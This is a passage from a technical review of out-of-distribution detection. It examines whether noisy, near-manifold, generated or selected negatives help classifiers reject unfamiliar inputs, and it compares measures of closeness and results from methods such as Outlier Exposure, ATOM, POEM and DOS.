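The most obvious difference is that the later encoders were frozen. The 2019 encoder trained on the negatives, so it could learn a filter for speckles. NIMGO's discriminator has to detect noise using features the backbone learned for recognising objects, and an unfamiliar object may disturb some of the same features. The nonlinear adaptor in SimpleNet and the poor result from Du and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, but neither tests it directly.

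Freezing the encoder does not rule out a shortcut, however. NIMGO draws on 64 layers, including early ones that respond to edges and fine texture, and its discriminator could use those to detect speckles. The VAE of Ran and colleagues also separated digits from clothing perfectly after training its encoder on noisy images. If that result is sound, noise negatives can work with a trainable encoder.

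The later encoders had also already learned a lot about objects, which may matter more than the freezing itself. Without any negatives, the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the object-detection benchmarks. The 2019 encoder learned only from pictures of clothing, and its KL score without negatives reached only 0.61. Noise negatives for a pretrained encoder only have to help draw a boundary around features that already reflect content, whereas in the VAE they would have had to help create such features.

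Noise strength is a less convincing explanation. Gaussian noise of 0.25 corresponds to α = 64 in NIMGO, well above the best range but far below the 150 to 200 at which FPR95 rose to the level of VOS. Noise as strong as in 2019 therefore still gave good detection on photographs with a frozen encoder. Clothing images may be different, but weaker noise might not have helped with them either, because even faint speckles show on their black backgrounds.

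The test outliers also differed. Digit images are as free of speckles as clothing images, but photographs from another collection may differ from the inliers in fine detail, which a noise-trained discriminator could detect. In addition, NIMGO trains an ordinary classifier, while the VAE has to model the inliers and map its negatives to a distant prior at the same time.

No published experiment appears to separate these explanations. One test would be to train NIMGO with the same images and noise but without freezing its backbone. The reverse test would be to train the 2019 VAE on clothing without negatives, freeze its encoder, and train a small discriminator on clean and noisy representations. If that discriminator still could not detect digits, freezing alone would not explain NIMGO's success.

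## What "near the manifold" means

Csiszárik and colleagues use more than one measure of closeness to the data. They call added noise a "rather natural choice" for near-manifold examples, but explain its poor results by saying that noisy copies are "semantically" far from the manifold. Both statements can be true because "near" can refer to distance in pixels, distance from the manifold, distance in an encoder's representation, or difficulty for a discriminator.

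### Four measures of closeness

Pixel distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance from an image x to the nearest training image xᵢ:

D_pixel(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

Euclidean distance between pixel values needs no model, but it is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. Suppose a handwritten 1 in a 28×28 image is a white stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 tall. Moving the stroke 3 pixels sideways turns 60 white pixels black and 60 black pixels white, so the image moves √120, or about 11 units, though it is still a 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel moves the image only about 7 units.

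Manifold distance is the distance from x to the nearest point m on the data manifold M, whether or not any training image lies there:

D_manifold(x) = min ‖x − m‖ over all m in M

M is unknown, so a common substitute for the distance to it is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, ‖x − g(h(x))‖, where h compresses the image to a short code and g decodes it. However, an image can lie on the manifold, at distance zero, and still be far from the training data. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes autoencoders that were trained on a single digit and reconstructed some other digits better than many examples of the digit they were trained on. The paper adds to the reconstruction error the Mahalanobis distance between the image's code and the average training code, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts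 for correlations. The combined score beat reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. With 8s as inliers, AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.836.

Representation distance depends on a chosen encoder f. One version averages the distances from f(x) to the k nearest representations of training images:

D_f(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖f(x) − f(x₍ⱼ₎)‖, for j = 1 to k

*Catalyst* (2026) gives this formula and describes the result as distance from the training manifold. But a different encoder would give different distances for the same images, even though the manifold in pixel space would not change.

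Difficulty is a property of a whole set of negatives, not of a single image. For a given discriminator, it can be defined as 1 − AUROC, which is 0 when the discriminator separates the negatives from the inliers perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Difficulty depends on how much the distributions of negatives and inliers overlap and, unless the discriminator is ideal, also on its features, architecture and training.

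In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, for example, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used features from a frozen network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. The outliers were faces with no age to estimate, such as those of dolls, statues and animals. Detectors not trained on these outliers had AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.675. Given examples of the outliers, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 0.857 on the same features and a logistic regression reached 0.983. Part of this separation came from the style of the outliers' source collection, because logistic regression also separated the inliers from ordinary human faces in that collection, with an AUROC of 0.936.

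Difficulty also varies between detectors of the same type. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, *DUO* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.876 for its diffusion-based detector, while most other diffusion-based detectors in the comparison were close to chance.

### What "semantically" refers to

In work on OOD detection, "semantic" usually refers to classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish semantic shifts, which introduce new classes, from covariate shifts, which change the image but not its label. They count noise as a covariate shift, so a noisy image of a shirt is semantically the same as a clean one. *Position* (2026) likewise treats corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs as near-OOD because they are semantically closer to the originals than images of house numbers are.

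Csiszárik and colleagues use "near" in almost the opposite sense. They infer how far noisy copies are from the manifold by how easily the encoder detects them, so "near" means hard for that encoder to detect, not close in pixel distance. They did not measure distance from the manifold.

### Constructing outliers off and on the manifold

Vernekar and colleagues made the manifold part of the definition. They trained a conditional VAE (one that also receives the class label) on images of digits or clothes and used its decoder as a model of the manifold. They then made off-manifold and on-manifold outliers to use as negatives.

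An off-manifold outlier starts from a training image x. The decoder's Jacobian at the image's code is

J(x) = ∂g(z)/∂z at z = h(x)

For MNIST it has 784 rows, one per pixel, and 8 columns, one per coordinate of the code. Each column gives the change in every pixel when one coordinate changes slightly, so the 8 columns together span the directions that run along the manifold. A vector v with Jᵀv = 0 is perpendicular to all of them. These vectors form the null space of Jᵀ, which has 784 − 8 = 776 dimensions. Vernekar and colleagues draw a random unit vector v from it and take a step of length β, between 0.1 and 1:

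x̃ = x + βv

About 99% of the squared length of isotropic noise already lies in the null space, so these negatives resemble ordinary noise negatives with a standard deviation of only 0.004 to 0.036.

These steps mostly changed background pixels, which is slightly puzzling because excluding only 8 of 784 directions should leave the object's pixels almost as free to change. Changes may just be easier to see against the black background, or the sampling may have favoured directions confined to the background.

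The steps also start from the real image, which the decoder does not reproduce exactly. A typical reconstruction error of 0.05 per pixel would put the real image 1.4 units from the decoder's manifold, which is farther than the longest step.

On-manifold outliers start from the codes instead. For each class, Vernekar and colleagues fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the codes of the training images. They then draw points uniformly from the surface of the ellipsoid

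(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = r²

with r large enough to enclose 95% of the training codes, and decode them into images. If the 8 coordinates really were Gaussian, r would be about 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for the median code. These outliers mostly differ from real images in the object itself. But one training image in twenty lies outside the ellipsoid, so some of the negatives may look like unusual but genuine digits.

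Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier with one extra class for both kinds of negative. In most experiments, they used its probability for that class as the outlier score. They mainly compared this method with one that trains a GAN and a classifier jointly. The table gives AUROCs for both methods and for an ordinary classifier, which flags an image when its highest class probability is low.

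| Inliers | Outliers | No negatives | GAN negatives | Off- and on-manifold negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.987 |
| Clothing | Letters | 0.623 | 0.611 | 0.979 |
| Digits | Letters | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.996 |
| Five clothing classes | Other five | 0.801 | 0.895 | 0.925 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.938 |

The negatives produced large gains when the outliers came from another dataset, but no improvement over the ordinary classifier when inliers and outliers were both digits. For clothing against digits, a score that used no negatives, based on Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features, did slightly better (0.995), though it had the advantage of being tuned on each outlier set.

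The comparison with the GAN tests more than the choice of negatives, because the two methods also train the classifier differently. The GAN-based method trains it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on negatives, whereas Vernekar and colleagues assign negatives to an additional class, as *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) had recommended. In a three-dimensional example, they also found that the GAN's samples covered only part of the boundary around the data.

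They did not report results for the two kinds of negative separately. This is a significant gap because the off-manifold negatives are nearly weak noise. If most of the gain came from them, the results would count against premise 3, that features learned from noise do not transfer. If most of it came from the on-manifold negatives, the results would support premise 4, that near-manifold negatives teach features that transfer.

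The closest thing to a separate test is *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), which trained the language model BERT to classify newsgroup posts. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) explains that because text isn't continuous, "manifold" here refers to the space of embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. The off-manifold examples are embeddings moved in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and the model is trained to make uncertain predictions on them. The on-manifold examples lie between two training texts and have a mixture of their labels, so they are additional inliers, not negatives.

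Kong and colleagues measured detection by an average F1 score over low confidence thresholds, on a scale where higher is better.

| Training | Outliers from another dataset | Unseen newsgroup categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 21.65 | 2.66 |
| Off-manifold examples only | 55.40 | 6.22 |
| On-manifold examples only, best setting | 43.87 | 7.94 |
| Both | 63.92 | 9.69 |

Off-manifold negatives helped more with outliers from another dataset, while on-manifold examples helped more with unseen categories from the same source. Very small off-manifold steps made the model underconfident on inliers, and very large ones weakened detection.

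### Six hard cases

The four measures often give conflicting results for the same image. The table shows their results for six cases, using a plain shirt of brightness 0.6 that covers half of a 784-pixel image with a black background. For the four altered shirts, pixel distance is measured from the original.

| Case | Pixel distance | Manifold distance | Representation distance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
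| Shirt with noise of 0.25 | 7 | Nearly 7 | Depends on the encoder's training | Very low |
| Slightly blurred shirt | About 1.8 | Small | Usually small | Low if the network measures sharpness |
| Adversarially perturbed shirt | Up to 0.56 | Up to 0.56 | Large in the attacked encoder | Low after training on such images |
| Shirt with shuffled pixels | About 12 | Large | Usually large | Very low if the network compares neighbouring pixels |
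| Letter among digits | Nearly zero for some letters | Zero if the manifold covers all handwriting | Depends on the encoder | High for O, low for K |
| Sample from a perfect generator | Same as for a new real shirt | Same as for a new real shirt | Same as for a new real shirt | Highest possible |

The blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. On a plain shirt 20 rows high, this changes only the pixels along the two sides, by 0.2 each. If the manifold comes from a VAE, whose decoder tends to produce soft images, the blurred shirt may be closer to the manifold than the original is.

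The adversarial perturbation changes every pixel by at most 0.02. It has the smallest pixel distance of the four alterations, but it is meant to cause a large change in the network under attack. It might barely affect another network. A discriminator trained on such images would easily detect them here because of the black background.

Shuffling an image's pixels doesn't change how many there are at each brightness. A discriminator that used only those counts could not detect the shuffling, but a convolutional network could immediately.

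The same outliers can be much harder for one detector to identify than for another. With digits as inliers and letters as outliers, the plain VAE's KL score had an AUROC of 0.64 in the 2019 experiment. In Vernekar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary classifier reached 0.936 and their own method reached 0.996. The letters were equally close to the digits in pixels in all three cases.

A sample from a perfect generator is the hardest possible negative, but it isn't an outlier. It can be far from the training images in pixel distance, because a new shirt can differ a lot from every shirt in the training set. A copy of a training shirt with a little noise added can be closer in pixel distance and still be a valid negative.

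### Closeness depends on the encoder

An encoder keeps the differences that its training task requires and may discard others. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped with the cats', and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs would have had to separate their representations.

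The training recipe can make the same outliers harder to distinguish from inliers, even when the classes stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet. Some recipes that raise classification accuracy, such as blending training images together, compressed the representations and increased the overlap between inliers and outliers.

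Closeness also changes while a single encoder trains. In the 2019 experiment, training moved negatives towards the distant negative prior, so the same image of a noisy shirt could start near a clean one and finish far away. The same would be true of any negative the encoder learned to reject. Letters were excellent negatives, yet they ended up far from clothing in the representation, so distance after training mostly measures whether training succeeded.

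When a method uses a trained network to generate negatives, the network determines what counts as close. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) chooses points relative to the representations of the training images and then generates an image from each one. *BOOD* (2025) looks for inliers close to a classifier's decision boundary by counting how many small steps it takes to change the predicted class. But that boundary lies between known classes, so an image near it, such as one between a cat and a dog, may be far from the edge of the region that cats and dogs occupy.

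### The circularity in premise 4

If "near" means "hard to separate", premise 4 is partly true by definition, because an encoder that cannot yet reject a negative must learn something new to reject it. The new features may still not transfer to unseen outliers.

Suppose someone adjusted every training image so that its pixel values, whole numbers from 0 to 255, had an odd sum. Raising one pixel by one step would make the sum even and give a negative only 0.004 units from the original. These negatives would be extremely hard for an ordinary network to reject, and learning to reject them would teach it nothing about shirts.

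The definition also makes the premise difficult to refute, because one can call noisy copies too easy, and hence far from the data, whenever noise fails, and close to the data whenever it works, as it did for NIMGO. Neither Csiszárik and colleagues nor Wilson and colleagues measured closeness in advance, so one cannot tell from their results which description is correct.

Other definitions of near-OOD combine closeness and difficulty in the same way. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) describes near-OOD samples as semantically close "and therefore harder to separate", and Valdenegro-Toro defines them as close to the training set and difficult to detect. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds that they lie directly on the in-distribution manifold. But an image can be on the manifold and still be far from the data. Also, a logistic regression easily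 separated the faces in Paplhám and colleagues' near-OOD set.

An independent measure would determine how close each negative is to the manifold before training, without using the encoder under test. For artificial negatives, a reasonable choice is a separate autoencoder trained only on inliers. Its reconstruction error estimates an image's distance from the manifold, and the Mahalanobis distance of the image's latent code measures how far the image lies from the data along the manifold. Both depend on the length of the code, so the experiment should include several lengths.

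Distance can also be measured with a frozen reference encoder, but the encoder may ignore differences that matter. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions in a network's representation raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of outliers could make others harder to detect, so a single reference encoder is unlikely to give the right distance for every outlier.

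Labels can make an encoder unnecessary. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) grades text outliers by whether they come from the same broad category as the inliers, another category in the same dataset, a different dataset, or no meaningful text at all. This works well for real examples but not for noisy copies, which keep the labels of the originals.

If closeness is measured independently of difficulty, an experiment could hold difficulty constant. The experimenter would first measure how easily a small network, separate from the detector, can tell generated images from real ones. They would then weaken the noise until noisy images were equally hard for that network to distinguish from real ones, and train one detector on each kind of negative. If the generated images were closer to the manifold and still led to better detection of unseen outliers, closeness would matter in its own right. If the advantage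 disappeared, difficulty would be the better explanation.

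## Conditions under which near-manifold negatives help

Premise 4 concerns inputs unlike any the detector trained on. A network can learn where the data end from negatives close to them, but most later outliers will lie elsewhere, so the network must extend the rejection it learns at the edge to inputs farther out. This cannot work for every outlier. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that no finite training procedure can guarantee detection of all outliers without some assumption about them.

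### Teaching a classifier to be unsure

An early version of premise 4 comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Their classifier learns to name the class of an inlier and to be unsure about a negative. It minimises the confidence loss

−log P(y|x) + β KL(U ‖ P(·|x̄))

where x is an inlier with label y, x̄ is a negative, U is the uniform distribution over the classes and β is a weight. The KL term is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability on the negative. At test time, a low highest class probability marks an outlier.

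Lee and colleagues use two classes of points in a plane to show why they want negatives close to the data. They first spread 100 negatives over a square 100 units wide, about one for every 100 square units. The classifier remained confident in areas around the data that it should have rejected. They then put 100 negatives in a square 40 units wide, about one for every 16 square units, and the classifier was confident only about the data and unsure elsewhere in the larger square. They expect that enough negatives in the larger square would have had the same effect, so in this example placing negatives close to the data mainly reduces how many are needed.

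For images, they generate negatives with a GAN whose generator minimises

β KL(U ‖ P(·|G(z))) + the usual GAN loss

where G(z) is the image it makes from a random vector z. The GAN loss pulls generated images towards the data, and the KL term pulls them towards places where the classifier is unsure, so they should end up near the edge. The classifier trains on them as negatives at the same time.

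The table gives FPR95 for this method, for an ordinary classifier, and for the confidence loss with real negatives. When the inliers were house numbers, the real negatives were CIFAR-10 photographs, and vice versa. LSUN is a collection of scenes.

| Inliers | Outliers | No negatives | Real negatives | GAN negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 53% | 0% (used in training) | 10% |
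| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 51% | 0% | 1% |
| House numbers | LSUN | 54% | 0% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86% | 0% (used in training) | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86% | 90% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86% | 90% | 61% |

Photographs were excellent negatives for the house-number classifier, although they look nothing like house numbers. However, the unseen outliers were also photographs. With house numbers as negatives, the CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject only house numbers. GAN negatives did better on both unseen sets, which supports premise 4, but Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each outlier set.

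In another comparison, photographs worked better than Gaussian noise as negatives for house numbers. The noise was generated from scratch, not added to real images. Each colour value was drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and clipped to between 0 and 1, which put about 62% of the values at exactly 0 or 1. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about noisy copies of real images.

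### A counterexample in the plane

Lee and colleagues' intuition is that the effect of training on negatives at the edge of the data might spread to the whole space outside it. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar and colleagues tested this with two Gaussian classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with standard deviation 1. They placed the negatives close around both classes and tested on points from a square 100 units wide.

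The classifier with the confidence loss was highly confident about many points far from the data. A classifier with a separate reject class, a third output trained on the negatives, rejected those points. When the negatives covered the whole square, both classifiers worked.

The reason is that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input. Some regions extend to infinity. As a point moves outward in one of them, the gaps between the outputs normally grow in proportion to the distance, so the probability of the class whose output grows fastest approaches 1. Confidence stays away from 1 only if two or more outputs tie for the fastest growth, and training does not enforce a tie where there are no negatives.

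Suppose a network's output for the right-hand class leads its output for the other class by 5 at the class centre, x = 10, and the lead has to be zero at a negative at x = 14. If the lead kept falling at the same rate, it would be −45 at x = 50, and the network would give the wrong class a probability of almost 1. For confidence to stay low, the lead has to stay flat beyond x = 14. Even a slope of 0.1 per unit there would give a lead of 3.6 at x = 50, or a confidence of 0.97.

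A reject class makes the same extrapolation useful. Suppose the reject output is 5 below the class output at x = 10 and 5 above it at x = 14. If the difference kept increasing at that rate, the reject output would be 95 above the class output at x = 50, and the network would reject that distant point with near certainty.

Vernekar and colleagues say they cannot guarantee this outcome. Pixel values are bounded, so the argument about infinity does not apply directly to images, although a network can also become overconfident at finite distances. The result still conflicts with Lee and colleagues' example, which used a network of the same size. One difference is that Lee and colleagues' negatives filled a square around the data, whereas Vernekar and colleagues' negatives stayed close to each class.

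### Four conditions

The evidence suggests that negatives near the data improve detection elsewhere when four conditions hold:

1. The negatives really lie outside the data.
2. They cover the edge of the data in every direction from which outliers may come.
3. They differ from the data in the features by which later outliers will differ.
4. The loss leads the network to reject points beyond the negatives as well.

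No theorem shows that these are sufficient in general, but there are experiments in which detection suffered when one of them was missing.

### Negatives that are really inliers

The harder a negative is to reject, the more likely it is to be an inlier. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how this affects detectors that choose their own negatives from a large pool. In each epoch, the detector scores 400,000 random images from the pool and sorts them from hardest to easiest to reject. It then trains, with a reject class, on a block of 100,000 consecutive images from that ranking. The training procedure also alters half of each batch adversarially to make the detector robust. A setting q determines where the block starts, from the hardest quarter (q = 0) to the easiest (q = 0.75).

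The pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. The table gives the average FPR95 over six outlier sets.

| Start of the block (q) | House numbers as inliers | CIFAR-10 as inliers | CIFAR-100 as inliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hardest) | 0.1% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.125 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 0.75 (easiest) | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

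The hardest negatives worked best for house numbers, which don't overlap with the pool, but worst for CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the pool containing near-duplicates of CIFAR photographs. When they switched to a shrunken version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, the hardest negatives worked best for all three datasets, as expected if this explanation is right.

Skipping the hardest images is a crude remedy, because the right number to skip depends on the pool. Chen and colleagues used separate validation data to choose q = 0.5 for CIFAR-100, although q = 0.125 did better on the ordinary test outliers. The easiest images were also a poor choice, giving the highest FPR95 of all for house numbers and CIFAR-10, as one would expect from the 2019 argument.

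### Covering the edge

Negatives on one side of the data may teach a detector nothing about the other side. A theorem in *RODEO* (2025) concerns a simple case of this. The inliers follow a Gaussian centred at the origin with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the negatives follow the same Gaussian centred at a′, and the test outliers follow it centred at a. The ideal classifier measures how far an input lies in the direction of a′ and rejects it beyond the halfway point, ‖a′‖/2. If θ is the angle between a and a′, it detects a share

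Φ(‖a‖ cos θ − ‖a′‖/2)

of the outliers, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose the outliers are centred 4 units from the centre of the in-distribution data. A detector trained on negatives centred at the same distance and in the same direction detects 98% of the outliers. This share falls to 50% if the negatives lie at an angle of 60° to the outliers, and to 2% at a right angle. It is also 50% if the negatives lie in the same direction as the outliers but 8 units away. By the theorem, moving negatives outward at a fixed angle raises the error when an attacker can alter the inputs slightly, provided the negatives are at least as far away as the outliers.

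This supports closeness less than it appears to, because in this model the distance of the negatives affects only where the classifier puts its threshold, and a threshold can be set from inliers alone. If the negatives lay in the right direction, a detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers would catch 99% of the outliers, whether the negatives were 4 or 8 units away. The angle would still matter because it changes the ranking, with AUROC falling from 0.998 at 0° to 0.92 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°. However, the calculation assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show whether closer negatives would reduce the number of samples needed.

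Generators often fail to cover the whole edge of the data. Lee and colleagues showed that their GAN's samples surrounded two Gaussian classes, but the classifier guiding it had already trained on negatives from a square around the data. When Vernekar and colleagues left out that earlier training, they found gaps in the coverage even after much tuning. They also found gaps in their three-dimensional example.

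### Features that later outliers share

Negatives that surround the data can still teach a detector the wrong difference. Auxiliary photographs usually come from a different collection than the inliers, and *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors tend to overfit the differences between collections. A detector that does this may miss an unfamiliar object in a photograph from the same source as the inliers.

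Near-manifold negatives can also fail to help with inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to make low-confidence predictions on other photographs. This improved detection of most sets of unfamiliar classes, but not of the handwritten digits in MNIST. They attribute the exception to how much digits differ from photographs.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. They used 200 ImageNet classes as inliers and the other 800 as negatives, so the two groups share a source and differ mainly in content. The table gives average FPR95 for two scores, the highest class probability and the energy score, each with and without negatives.

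| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability, no negatives | 70% | 55% |
| Class probability, with negatives | 59% | 55% |
| Energy, no negatives | 70% | 54% |
| Energy, with negatives | 61% | 58% |

The negatives clearly improved detection of near-OOD images, but at this threshold they left far-OOD detection unchanged or slightly worse. Far-OOD AUROC still rose slightly for both scores, from 0.888 to 0.905 and from 0.893 to 0.897, so the overall ranking improved.

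### A loss that carries rejection outward

In the example with two Gaussian classes, the confidence loss did not extend rejection to points farther out. But a reject class sometimes generalises worse on real images. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and house numbers as negatives, Lee and colleagues found that a reject-class detector had an FPR95 of 100% on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, compared with 90% for the confidence loss, because it had learned to recognise house numbers. A reject class probably works best when the negatives surround the data, as they did in the Gaussian example.

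Wan and colleagues change the target for negatives. They argue that demanding equal probabilities for all classes suppresses the classifier's predictions too strongly and can narrow the gap between inliers and outliers. Their target is the classifier's own prediction, softened by dividing its outputs by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. An infinite T would give equal probabilities, but their analysis supports a finite one.

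Rejection can also generalize too far. Li and colleagues found that training on auxiliary negatives lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of familiar classes.

In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn two low-dimensional subspaces of the representation, one that reconstructs inliers' features well and one that does the same for auxiliary negatives. The score compares an input's reconstruction errors in the two subspaces. An outlier unlike both groups should have large errors in both, so its score depends on which error is larger. The method therefore still needs negatives that resemble later outliers in some way.

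### What Outlier Exposure found

Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of natural auxiliary negatives. Its loss on negatives is equivalent to the one used by Lee and colleagues. With negatives from 80 Million Tiny Images, the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR photographs from the pool and did not tune the method to the test outliers.

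They had also tried noisy copies of the training images and reported in 2018 that these failed, a year before Csiszárik and colleagues made their argument. The classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new outliers no better than before. This independently supports premises 1 to 3 with a different kind of network, whose encoder was also trained on the negatives. They give no figures or noise strength, so we can't tell whether weaker noise would have helped.

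Training with natural negatives improved the CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of pure Gaussian noise, raising its AUROC from 0.947 to 0.996. Natural negatives also helped with the problem that Nalisnick and colleagues found in generative models. Fine-tuning with them raised the AUROC of a density model trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.158 to 0.758 against house numbers.

Detectors trained with generated negatives performed between those trained with noise and those trained with natural images. Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings, using one model for all test outliers, and then fine-tuned that model with natural negatives. The table gives the average AUROC.

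| Inliers | No negatives | GAN negatives | GAN, then natural negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |

Without tuning to each outlier set, the GAN's advantage was small. These GANs date from before 2018, and better generators might do more.

Closeness was neither necessary nor sufficient for negatives to help. Natural photographs helped a house-number classifier detect emojis, although they resemble neither house numbers nor emojis. CIFAR-10 photographs resemble those of CIFAR-100 but hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, probably because ten classes offer too little variety. To test the effect of variety, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier negatives from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection for which higher is better, was 0.785 with 10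 classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50, and barely changed with more.

In text, on the other hand, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the auxiliary data to look more like the inliers. They suggest that, without this step, a network can identify the negatives from easy cues. Csiszárik and colleagues give the same explanation for noise.

They also tried giving more weight to the hardest negatives, which improved detection of the hardest outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse. They concluded that training on hard or close negatives does not necessarily give a detector everything it needs to reject other kinds of outlier.

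### Hard outliers or diverse ones

Later methods for choosing negatives from a pool select for variety as well as hardness. Greedy selection, which always takes the hardest images, relies entirely on the detector's current boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. If that boundary is wrong, the detector may never train on the images that would correct it.

*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) addresses this by selecting negatives under uncertainty. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a linear layer that separates inliers from outliers. In each epoch, it draws one set of weights and selects the 50,000 images, out of 400,000, that lie closest to the resulting boundary. The weights vary between draws, so the detector trains on images near several possible boundaries. With downsampled ImageNet as the pool, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 15.1%, compared with 19.3%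 for random selection with the same loss and 20.0% for greedy selection with a reject class. Tripling the number of random negatives still gave 19.2%.

In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explicitly require variety by grouping candidate images by their features at each training step and taking the hardest image from each group. They had found that greedy selection drew almost twice as many images from one of six groups as from another. The table gives their average FPR95 for CIFAR-100 with a pool of 300,000 images from Tiny Images and with the much larger shrunken ImageNet.

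| Selection | Tiny Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.9% | 7.6% |
| Greedy | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| POEM | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| DOS | 24.4% | 3.2% |

POEM uses an energy loss here, and the other three methods use a reject class. When all four used the energy loss on Tiny Images, FPR95 was 38% for random selection, 85% for greedy selection, 56% for POEM and 29% for DOS. Greedy selection did worse than random selection with both pools and both losses. The pool mattered even more than the method, since random images from ImageNet did far better than the best selection from Tiny Images.

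Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small size of the Tiny Images pool. Near-duplicates may also have contributed, since Chen and colleagues suspected that this collection contains them. DOS takes only one image from each group, so it would pick fewer duplicates if they fell into the same few groups. Its advantage may therefore come partly from avoiding hidden inliers. A separate test better isolates the effect of variety. With equal numbers of negatives, selecting evenly from six groups gave a much lower FPR95 than selecting from one.

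Yao and colleagues found that detection stayed fairly stable when they reduced the number of images but kept all 1,000 categories. Detection became significantly worse for every method they tested when they removed categories and kept the number of images fixed. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) also reports more errors with less varied negatives.

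Variety can also mean balance across the known classes. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) studies training sets in which some classes are common and others rare. Its method selects equal numbers of three kinds of outliers: those that resemble common classes, those that resemble rare classes, and those that resemble neither. It does this because a detector can confuse an outlier with either a common or a rare class.

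Three of these papers offer theorems in support of their selection methods, but the assumptions leave much of premise 4 untested:

- *ATOM* models the inliers as a Gaussian and the detector as a ball that rejects everything outside it. The useful negatives lie on a sphere around the inliers, mixed with hidden inliers and many distant outliers. Under these assumptions, selection reduces the number of inliers needed by a factor of γ², where γ measures the gap between inliers and outliers. A ball carries rejection outward automatically, and the sphere provides coverage in every direction, so the theorem takes both for granted.
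- *POEM* assumes two mirror-image Gaussians and a linear classifier. It gives a better bound on the error when the negatives lie closer to the boundary on average. However, the outliers in the error bound follow the same distribution as the negatives, so the result does not concern unseen kinds of outlier.
- Yao and colleagues prove that adding new categories to a set of negatives cannot raise their upper bound on the detection error. They assume that all negatives lie outside the data and that the larger set contains the smaller one. The proof does not cover a fixed budget, where adding easy but varied negatives means giving up some hard ones.

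## How near-manifold negatives are made, and what they gain

Selecting negatives requires a pool of real images that includes suitable ones. A developer without such a pool can make negatives from the training data, as Lee and colleagues did with a GAN. Newer methods alter images or features, and most reportedly improve detection compared with the same network without negatives. However, they often also change the loss, the encoder or the outlier score, so experiments that change only the negatives are the most useful.

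### Flawed copies from a generative model

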